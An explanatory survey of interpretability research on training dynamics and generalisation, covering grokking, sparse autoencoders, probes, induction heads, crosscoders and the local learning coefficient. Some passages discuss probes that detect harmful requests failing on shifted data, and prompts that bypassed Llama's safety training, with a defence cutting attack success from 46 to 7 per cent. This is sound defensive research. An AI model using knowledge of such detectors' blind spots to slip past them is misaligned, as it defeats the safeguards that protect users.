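Zhong and colleagues could distinguish the two algorithms using only finished networks. When they isolated one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula for 75 per cent. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), also using finished networks, argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Whether two networks have learned "the same" algorithm therefore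 depends on how detailed the description is.

The role of weight decay also turned out to be more complicated. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some similar constraint, yet the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers an explanation. Without weight decay, rounding errors in computer arithmetic can reduce the learning signal from many examples to exactly zero, so learning stops before the network generalises. Grokking also does not depend on trigonometry. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression.

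Some theories of how networks form their representations have led to predictions that inspecting one finished network would hardly have suggested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This account predicted that a network that had grokked could go back to memorising if trained further on too few examples, and that some networks would generalise late and only in part. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

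It was also unclear why a network ends up with its particular frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that, in a simplified two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that starts with the largest magnitude and the best-aligned phase wins, so the random starting weights determine the outcome. The finished network shows which frequency won but not why. Knowing why would not improve predictions of the network's sums, though, because networks with different frequencies give the same answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that training need not find trigonometric features just because they can solve the task, and tries to derive their appearance from the statistics of the training data.

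### Neurons left over from the first epoch

Training can leave behind structure that looks important but isn't. The neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class of object are an example. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed these neurons through the training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

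(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average activity for the class that activates it most and r is its average for all other classes. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and then fell over the next few, without disappearing. Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the early peak mattered by adding a strong penalty on selectivity in these layers. Applying the penalty throughout training clearly lowered final accuracy, but adding it after the first epoch made little difference. When they applied the penalty from the start and lifted it after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. They suspect that the network is almost linear early in training, which lets later layers reuse crude class signals from earlier ones. They do not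 know how this helps the rest of training.

In ten trained networks, disabling the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers did less harm than disabling neurons at random. Inspecting the finished networks was therefore enough to show that selective neurons were a poor guide to how the networks worked. Inspection could not show that a permanent penalty on selectivity does much more harm when it starts before the first epoch than when it starts after that epoch. This difference matters to someone designing a training procedure, but much less to someone predicting what a finished classifier will do.

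### Changing when grammatical attention appears

Removing part of a trained network does not always show whether the network needed it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads in BERT that connect grammatically related words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads from a trained model does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the model needs them for grammar, because the heads could be a remnant of early training to which the rest of the network has adapted. Removing them would then do damage even if the model could have done without them from the start. When Chen and colleagues compared models trained from different random seeds, those with more of this attention pattern were no better at language tasks.

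They therefore intervened during training, by changing the loss to

ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ suppresses the attention pattern and a negative one promotes it. The grammar score comes from BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. It is the share of pairs in which the model rates the acceptable sentence as more likely, so guessing gives 0.5. In ordinary training, the attention pattern appeared abruptly and the grammar score began to rise soon afterwards. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

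| Attention pattern | Ordinary loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The model learned grammar less well when the pattern was suppressed throughout training, which supports the claim that it needs the pattern to learn grammar well. A sceptic could reply that the penalty also discourages the model from using the words that a grammatical judgement depends on, whether or not any head specialises in them. The model still scored 0.67, so it may have learned some grammar in other ways, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

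More surprisingly, brief suppression slightly improved the loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which appears after about 6,000 steps if they suppress the pattern. If they continued the suppression well beyond that point, the usual sudden rise in the pattern never came, even after they removed the penalty. Similarly, the maze agents' early goals held back later ones.

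These effects are differences between BERT models with different training histories, so studying one finished model could not have revealed them. Knowing about them is useful when deciding how to train the next model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether knowing a model's training history improves predictions of how it will handle unfamiliar sentences.

### Facts that a network can recall but not combine

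Checkpoints can also show that a measurement is misleading. Suppose a network has learned that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth's employer is a bank. To name the employer of Anna's mother straight away, it must combine the two facts without writing down "Beth". In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts of this form about 2,000 invented entities, along with 273,600 two-step questions.

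The two-step training questions used only 95 per cent of the facts, which Ye and colleagues call in-distribution. The other 5 per cent appeared in training only as single facts. Ye and colleagues call them out-of-distribution, although it is only their use in a two-step question that is unfamiliar. The network learned in three stages:

- **Memorisation:** it learned the facts and the training questions, but answered almost no new two-step questions.
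- **ID generalisation:** it began to answer new combinations of two ID facts.
- **Cross-distribution generalisation:** much later, it began to answer questions with an OOD fact in the first step and an ID fact in the second.

The network never learned to answer questions with an OOD fact in the second step. To find out why, Ye and colleagues removed all training questions that used certain ID facts in the second step, but still presented those facts alone and in the first step. The network then failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second step, and did as well as before on the rest. In the example, it could be able to name Beth's employer but not the employer of Anna's mother.

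The two steps differ because a transformer of this kind processes each token using only that token and the earlier ones. The question "Anna, mother, employer" begins with "Anna, mother", which is also a single-fact question, so practice on single facts also shapes the first step. The second step has to start from an internal representation of Beth instead of the word "Beth", and single facts don't train the network to do that. Even the first step generalised only when ID facts were common enough, at 80 per cent of the facts but not at 50 or 30 per cent.

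Ye and colleagues then tried to decode the intermediate entity, Beth in the example, from the network's middle layers. They succeeded in 92.1 per cent of cases involving ID facts during memorisation, and in 99.9 per cent by the third stage. Decoding therefore worked almost as well before the network could answer new questions. A researcher who saw only the finished network would miss this, and might take the decoded entity as the explanation of the network's reasoning.

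A better sign was whether the network represented Beth in the same way when it identified her from different facts, such as her being Anna's mother or Carl's manager. Representations based on ID facts became more alike as ID generalisation developed, and those based on OOD facts became similar to them as cross-distribution generalisation developed. This similarity is not sufficient either, because in a larger model with 1.5 billion weights it appeared well before the model could reliably answer new questions.

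Someone inspecting the finished network could measure this similarity, but would also find the entities easy to decode, and would have less reason to prefer one measurement to the other. One clue is that the network fails on questions with an OOD second step, even though the intermediate entity is just as readable. Testing would also reveal those failures, but Ye and colleagues found their cause, a lack of matching training questions, only when they changed the training data.

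### How training sentences decide between two rules

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied how training data affect which rule a model learns for turning statements into questions. Li and colleagues' models had learned either a surface rule (move the first auxiliary verb) or a hierarchical rule (move the main clause's auxiliary) for this task. Only the hierarchical rule works on the unfamiliar sentences.

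The training data also contained statements that the network only had to repeat. Some were centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Others had the extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". Qin and colleagues trained networks on different mixtures, with 50 random seeds for each. Every network got all the familiar questions right. None of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule when there were no centre-embedded statements to repeat. Most learned it when all the repeated statements were centre-embedded, though they had never seen such a statement turned into a question.

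Qin and colleagues attribute this to the demands of predicting the next word. When a clause separates a subject from its verb, the nearest words are poor predictors of the verb, so a network predicts better if it tracks the structure of the sentence. It can then use that structure when it forms questions.

Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made some runs unstable. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average size of the change in OOD accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. If accuracy goes from 20 to 80 to 30 per cent, the changes are 60 and 50 points, so the average is 55. Runs that settled ended at 0 or 100 per cent OOD accuracy, and in some mixtures the random seed determined which. The other runs kept swinging between the rules, while their loss and ID accuracy stayed steady.

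The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. With fewer than five structures among the centre-embedded statements, networks memorised them and could not extend the hierarchical rule to new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when 99 per cent of the repeated statements had the extra clause at the end, greater variety in the remaining 1 per cent made networks settle on the surface rule. This counts against the view that broad data are enough, since variety can also make a network apply the wrong rule more consistently.

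Testing the finished network on a few unfamiliar sentences would identify the rule if the run has settled, and the attention patterns that Li and colleagues studied might give some indication without such sentences. If the run is unstable, the test result would be accurate for the final weights but weak evidence of how the network would behave after another 2,000 steps of training. A developer could detect the instability by testing checkpoints, but only with unfamiliar sentences already available. Qin and colleagues had to train networks on different data to discover that centre-embedded statements favour the hierarchical rule. Their artificial language had only 72 words, and they caution that the findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks.

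## Whether interpretations still hold on unfamiliar data

Nanda and colleagues could check their account of how a network does modular addition against every pair of numbers. Researchers who study larger networks see only a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and they usually simplify the network's activity before they interpret it. Their explanations help with extrapolation only if they still describe the network when the data change.

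### Simplified copies of a bracket network

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed early on that interpretations can fail on unfamiliar data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. After `([]{`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be `}` and the one after that `)`.

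The trained networks seemed to use a simple algorithm. The first layer calculated the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the most recent bracket that was still open. An attention head does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current token (the query) with a list for each token it can draw on (the keys), and giving most weight to the best match. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in the second layer in three ways, and left the rest of the network alone:

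- Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions along which queries and keys vary most, measured on 1,000 training strings.
- Clustering sorts queries and keys into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best match. It does not depend on any data.

They then compared the simplified copies with the original on new strings. Some had the same structure as training strings, meaning the same order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of bracket type. Others had new structures or deeper nesting.

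| Test strings | Original network | Copy reduced to four dimensions | Copy with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly always agrees with the original | Agrees with the original |
| New structures | Almost perfect | Often disagrees | Agrees with the original |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% correct | Often disagrees | Slightly more accurate than the original |

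A researcher who studied the four-dimensional copy would have expected the network to fail on new structures that it handled well. One-hot attention passed the test on new structures, but it made the network look better at deep nesting than it was.

### How a simplification can be right and then wrong

Suppose a network outputs yes when u + 5v is positive, where u and v are two internal numbers. On familiar inputs, u ranges from −10 to 10 and v stays within 0.1 of zero. Because v hardly varies on these inputs, a researcher drops it from a simplified version of the network. This changes the sum by at most 0.5, which rarely affects the output. Then suppose an unfamiliar input gives u = −10 and v = 4. The full sum is 10, so the network outputs yes, but the simplified version gives −10 and outputs no.

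One-hot attention goes wrong in a different way. Suppose the original model gives the correct bracket the largest single weight, 0.45, but gives two brackets of another type 0.55 in total. The original may then predict the wrong type. The one-hot copy uses only the correct bracket and answers correctly, so it doesn't reproduce the original's error. Friedman and colleagues found that the original's attention did spread to other brackets in this way on deeper strings.

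They saw similar gaps in four-layer transformers that predicted the next character of computer code. When the models were trained on Java, their simplified copies matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go, though not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, perhaps because copying a name requires attention to exactly the right place. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

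All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger errors.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers now often simplify language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A typical SAE for Llama 3.1 8B takes the 4,096 numbers that represent a token at one layer and describes them with a dictionary of 65,536 features. Only a small share of the features should be active for any one token.

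Let x be the list of numbers from the model. The SAE first calculates a strength for each feature, then uses the strengths to rebuild x:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here z is the list of strengths, and each column of D is the direction in the model's activity that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours descriptions that use few features. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k largest strengths. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) uses TopK to study transformers trained on recordings of brain activity.

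For example, suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild x with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild x alone with a strength of 5, so training selects it. A dictionary without the third direction would still rebuild x perfectly, but would divide it into different parts.

After training an SAE, researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. They can score the description by checking whether another model can use it to tell where the feature is active. Neither the training nor this score requires the description to be accurate for other kinds of text. The SAE is also a network trained on a sample, so it can fail on unfamiliar data, as can the model it is used to interpret.

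### Whether the features belong to the model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7, where 1 means the two directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

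Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. SAEs trained with the penalty on activation strengths were more stable than TopK ones. Overlap also increased with longer training but decreased with larger dictionaries.

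Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest match in the other SAE was active on fragments of words, often foreign ones. So if an inspector trains one SAE and finds no feature for some shortcut, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the shortcut. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features it uses.

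A good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are real either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues asked whether plausible descriptions show that a model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

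Heap and colleagues also replaced each word in a trained model's input with random numbers to check that the score could detect failure, and the score fell close to chance. They suggest that text has a regular structure, which even a random network preserves. For example, a network doesn't need to learn anything to have a feature for a single word.

In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts should, while those in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The result therefore shows only that a high average score cannot establish that a trained model's SAE features reflect something learned. It does not show that those features are illusions.

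### Tests against simple probes

If SAE features matched the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should ignore accidental patterns and transfer well to new data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing classifiers based on SAE features with ordinary probes, which read the model's internal activity directly. Across 113 classification tasks using Google's Gemma 2 9B, adding SAE classifiers to a set of standard methods brought no overall improvement, even with little training data or unbalanced classes.

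They also created shifted test sets for eight tasks, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally did better on these too. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. It responded mainly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, so the description was accurate only for the data it was based on.

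Kantamneni and colleagues also had an AI model rank eight features by relevance to help them remove accidental ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the failure therefore came from relevant features that did not transfer.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had expected SAEs to help most on unfamiliar data. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets. The test included new ways of disguising harmful requests and of making harmless ones look harmful. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. Classifiers using about 20 SAE features did nearly as well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

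Smith and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. This probe did worse than the original probe by 0.0018 on familiar data and by 0.048 on shifted data, about 27 times as much. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered until the data changed, much as dimensionality reduction did in the bracket networks.

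Ordinary probes are not always reliable under shift either. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked in Gemma 2 for a representation of whether it could answer a question. Probes trained on one set of reading questions classified about 90 per cent of similar questions correctly, against about 80 per cent for the best SAE features. On other sets, the accuracy of both varied widely, and the ordinary probe did badly on questions about celebrities. The SAEs contained features that worked on some of these sets, but a search on the original questions did not select them. Several features fitted the original questions, and nothing in those questions showed which features would transfer.

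*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A cut-off chosen on one dataset did not suit another. A high AUROC can hide this problem because it measures only whether harmful requests rank above harmless ones.

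### Replies from defenders of SAEs

Because of these results, Smith and colleagues gave SAE research a lower priority, though they still consider SAEs useful for exploring data. Using one, for example, they had found that only the harmless prompts in their training set contained questions. They corrected this before training, which presumably helped the ordinary probes as well.

Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test SAEs directly. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that depends on few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. Marks and colleagues had earlier used SAEs this way to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of professions, without any examples that separated gender from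 profession. Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words also works well on that task, which makes the success less impressive.

In reply to Marks, a member of the DeepMind team argued that harmful intent is a concept developers care about, so a large gap between SAEs and probes still counts against SAEs. Another reader pointed out that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the one people used to label the data. An SAE could then describe the model correctly and still do badly on the labels. This reader proposed testing whether SAE features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

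That is closer to what developers need for extrapolation, and some evidence is encouraging. Before fine-tuning a language model, Zhang et al. (2026) used SAE features to predict how the training would affect its performance in other domains (*SAE as a Crystal Ball*). The predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual changes, so they accounted for about half of the variation or more.

Other positive results depend on what the SAE features are compared with. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues found that, on safety-related tasks, SAE features beat probes, which are classifiers based on the model's raw activity. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that those probes read only a single token. In their own tests, SAE classifiers that used the whole text beat single-token probes on 19.6 per cent of datasets, but this fell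 to 8.7 per cent when the probes could also use the whole text.

Researchers are also revising SAE designs. One known fault is absorption, in which a general feature stops responding where a more specific one applies. For instance, a feature for words that start with L may not respond to "lion" if "lion" has its own feature. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* attributes failures on unfamiliar data partly to training objectives that leave the features underspecified, and proposes a new training constraint to reduce absorption. Progress is hard to judge because the standard tests also have faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that researchers should stop using two measures from the main test suite, including one that tests the removal of spurious correlations.

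### Unfamiliar inputs activate more features

An SAE might be useful on unfamiliar data even if its features are unstable, because an input being hard to describe with those features can indicate that it is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* tests this with the TinyStories model, whose training data contained essentially no typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30 per cent more features became active in the sixth layer than for the same text without typos.

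The researchers combined two signs of unfamiliarity into an energy score:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the training data. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, giving more weight to rare ones. Here pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature with a strength of 2 adds about 9.2 if it is active on 1 per cent of those examples, but nothing if it is active on half of them.

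With typos in half the words, the average energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7. SAEs trained from three other random starting points gave nearly identical results. The energy can therefore be stable even when the individual features vary between training runs, which avoids the problem Paulo and Belrose found.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, though the energy scores of clean and altered text overlapped more, probably because its training data contained typos. Typos in 5 per cent of the words in exam questions cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent, and more typos activated more extra features. Prompts that bypassed Llama's safety training also activated more features than prompts that failed.

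The researchers then trained Llama to make its feature strengths on successful attacks more like those on unsuccessful ones. On new prompts, the attack success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent, while accuracy on exam questions barely changed. They tried the same approach on questions about error-filled speech transcripts. Accuracy on the transcripts rose from 49.5 to 58.3 per cent, but accuracy on clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0 to 67.9 per cent. The gap shrank by only about one point, so most of the gain was a general improvement rather than one specific to unfamiliar data.

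### Whether a method can signal that its explanation has failed

Researchers can compare a simplified copy with the original network on any new input without knowing the correct answer. If the two disagree, the explanation no longer holds for that input. Friedman and colleagues' comparisons would have shown that both the four-dimensional copy and one-hot attention failed this check. But researchers can run it only once they have the unfamiliar input, so it cannot replace a prediction made beforehand.

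Developers can also get some warning that an SAE is becoming less reliable by monitoring its reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, after further training on new kinds of pictures. As the pictures grew less like those in ImageNet, an SAE trained on the original model had higher reconstruction error, and answers based on its reconstructions became less accurate.

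A high energy score shows that an input is unusual, but not that the model will get it wrong. For example, the score distinguishes Shakespeare and modern poetry from TinyStories, but a broadly trained model may handle poetry well. A rise in average energy alongside a fall in average accuracy also doesn't establish that the score identifies which questions a model gets wrong. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation addresses that problem more directly, because it tests whether the usual variable produced the answer.

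The opposite error, a normal energy score when the interpretation has failed, is more dangerous. An SAE could accurately reconstruct a French sentence about a living room from other features while the feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" stayed inactive. The score might then be normal, and an inspector who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the sentence did not mention a living room. A normal score also would not rule out a change in what a component does. Li and colleagues' ablations showed that the same attention heads can have different effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings.

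## Whether current methods can explain how representations form

An SAE describes a network at one moment in training, so it cannot by itself explain how a representation formed. Some methods for studying formation only describe what formed and when. Others also predict what will form, and a few let developers change it. Biderman and colleagues treat prediction and control as signs of understanding. Description is a weaker sign, because someone could record every step of training without knowing why any of them happened.

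### Induction heads

Researchers have tracked the circuit that continues repeated phrases more closely through training than any other. It needs attention heads in two layers. For example, a model might read "Lena Ortiz arrived late because Lena" and have to predict the next token, where each word is one token.

1. At "Ortiz", a previous-token head in an earlier layer records that the token before was "Lena".
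2. At the second "Lena", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position with that record, and finds "Ortiz".
3. The induction head copies "Ortiz" forward, which makes it a more likely prediction.

The circuit works for names that never appeared in training, because it matches tokens within the text instead of recalling facts about them.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how induction heads form. The researchers measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text, by comparing the loss late in a passage with the loss near the start. In models of many sizes, induction heads appeared abruptly after a few billion tokens of training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. When the researchers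 changed the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, the jump came earlier.

They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They could support this in small models by disabling the heads, but in large models their evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; big,", for example, the task is to give opposites, and copying cannot produce the answer "small", which doesn't appear in the prompt. In 12 language models, learning from examples depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been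 induction heads earlier in training. The original account was therefore right about what formed and when, but it probably overstated how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning.

The parts of a circuit can also change while the circuit keeps doing the same thing. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Individual heads gained or lost roles during training, but the algorithm stayed the same. An explanation in terms of the algorithm can therefore still hold after one in terms of particular heads has gone out of date. Models of different sizes also acquired each ability after similar amounts of text, so a developer could study a small model to estimate when a larger one will acquire an ability.

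Developers can also change how induction heads form. When Wang and Murfet gave repeated phrases four times the usual weight in training, their small models often grew three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Suppressing repeated phrases had side effects, such as changing how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. Researchers can therefore describe, partly predict and partly control how induction heads form. However, induction heads are an unusually easy case, because they perform a simple operation that people could specify in advance.

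### Crosscoders across checkpoints

For most abilities, nobody knows which circuit to look for. An SAE can suggest candidates, but separate SAEs trained on separate checkpoints produce separate dictionaries, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether a feature at one checkpoint is the same as a feature at another. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. For three checkpoints with activity x₁, x₂ and x₃, it calculates a single list of feature strengths,

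z = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b)

and then uses z to rebuild the activity of each checkpoint with that checkpoint's own set of directions. A feature that matters at only one checkpoint will have a long direction there and short ones elsewhere.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They applied crosscoders to the middle layer of three models with about a billion weights each. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would change the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect. For example, if the effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the shares are 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

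Pythia 1B's accuracy on these tests rose from near chance to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Its early features mostly detected particular words or fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans". Later features detected grammatical classes, such as plural nouns for people. After 4 billion tokens the model's accuracy barely changed, but its features kept changing. A feature for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at the last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens. A developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the model had finished learning agreement.

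BLOOM, a multilingual model, started with separate features for some languages and later merged many of them. Late in training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many of their most important features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and many of the features Hindi shared with the others were for punctuation. This matters for unfamiliar data because a shared feature might let the model use a skill learned in one language in another, but Bayazit and colleagues did not test that.

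Their method describes formation in more detail than a test score can, but it doesn't explain why grammatical features replace word detectors or predict when they will. The descriptions also depend on which checkpoints the researchers compare and how they label the features, and many early features had no clear meaning. Crosscoders trained from three random seeds all reconstructed the model's activations well, but SAEs can do that while learning different features. A researcher would want to see the same feature replacement in more than one crosscoder before relying on it.

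### Estimating complexity by sampling nearby weights

Supporters of singular learning theory hope to detect new structure without labelling features at all, by measuring the local learning coefficient (LLC), the theory's measure of a solution's complexity. They cannot calculate the volume of good weight settings directly in a network with millions of weights, so they sample it. Starting from the trained weights, they take many small steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on a random batch of data, pulls them back towards the trained values, and adds random noise. The estimate is

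λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

The estimate measures complexity because it counts the directions that the data constrain. Suppose that moving one weight by u raises the loss by ½μu², where the curvature μ is higher if the loss rises more steeply. Without the pull towards the trained values, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), so the weight adds exactly ½ to the estimate, whatever its curvature. The curvature has no effect because samples stay closer to the trained value when the loss is steeper, which cancels the steeper rise. A weight with no influence on the loss adds nothing.

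The pull makes the count less clean. If its strength is γ, the weight adds

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for a closely related measurement. With these settings, a weight with a curvature of 1,000 adds 0.495 to the result, while one with a curvature of 10 adds 0.25. The result therefore depends on both the curvature and the researcher's settings.

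Researchers can check sampling-based estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) only in networks whose true LLC is known, and nobody knows it for a transformer. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, because their true LLC can be calculated. In networks of up to about 100 million weights, it finds that samplers that adapt their step size give the best estimates.

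Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, accept this limit and rely more on the order of their estimates than on the values. They refine the measure in two ways. To find the complexity of one attention head, they vary only that head's weights. To find which data the head is specialised for, they measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code.

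Wang and colleagues applied both refinements to a two-layer language model. When they grouped the heads by how their complexity changed over training, the groups matched the roles that other methods had identified. In the second layer, the heads with low complexity carried out simple rules such as induction and bracket matching, while those with high complexity had memorised many common sequences of tokens. Two induction heads had almost the same complexity on ordinary text, but one was clearly more complex on code, so they predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn, and the examples on which the model's performance fell most confirmed the difference.

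This is good evidence that the measure can point to structure before anyone has identified it, but the measure still cannot show what that structure is. *Embryology of a Language Model* reviews five stages in the training of a small model of this kind. In the first four, the model learns common pairs of tokens, then longer sequences, then previous-token heads, then induction heads. Researchers could not determine what mainly changed in the fifth.

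### What susceptibilities add

An LLC measured on code shows that a head matters for code. It doesn't show which training examples shaped the head. Susceptibilities address that question by estimating how some property of the network would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. The property, φ, might be the average rise in loss when one head's weights vary. The susceptibility of φ to an example is

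χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that example, L is the average loss over the data, and Cov is their covariance over the sampled weights, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

Suppose there are two sampled settings. In one, the loss on the example is 1 below the average loss and φ is 3. In the other, the loss on the example is 1 above the average loss and φ is 5. The covariance is 1, so χ is −1, and more weight on the example should lower φ, because extra weight favours settings that do well on the example, and here those settings also have a lower φ. One set of samples can provide estimates for a very large number of examples, without retraining the network for each one.

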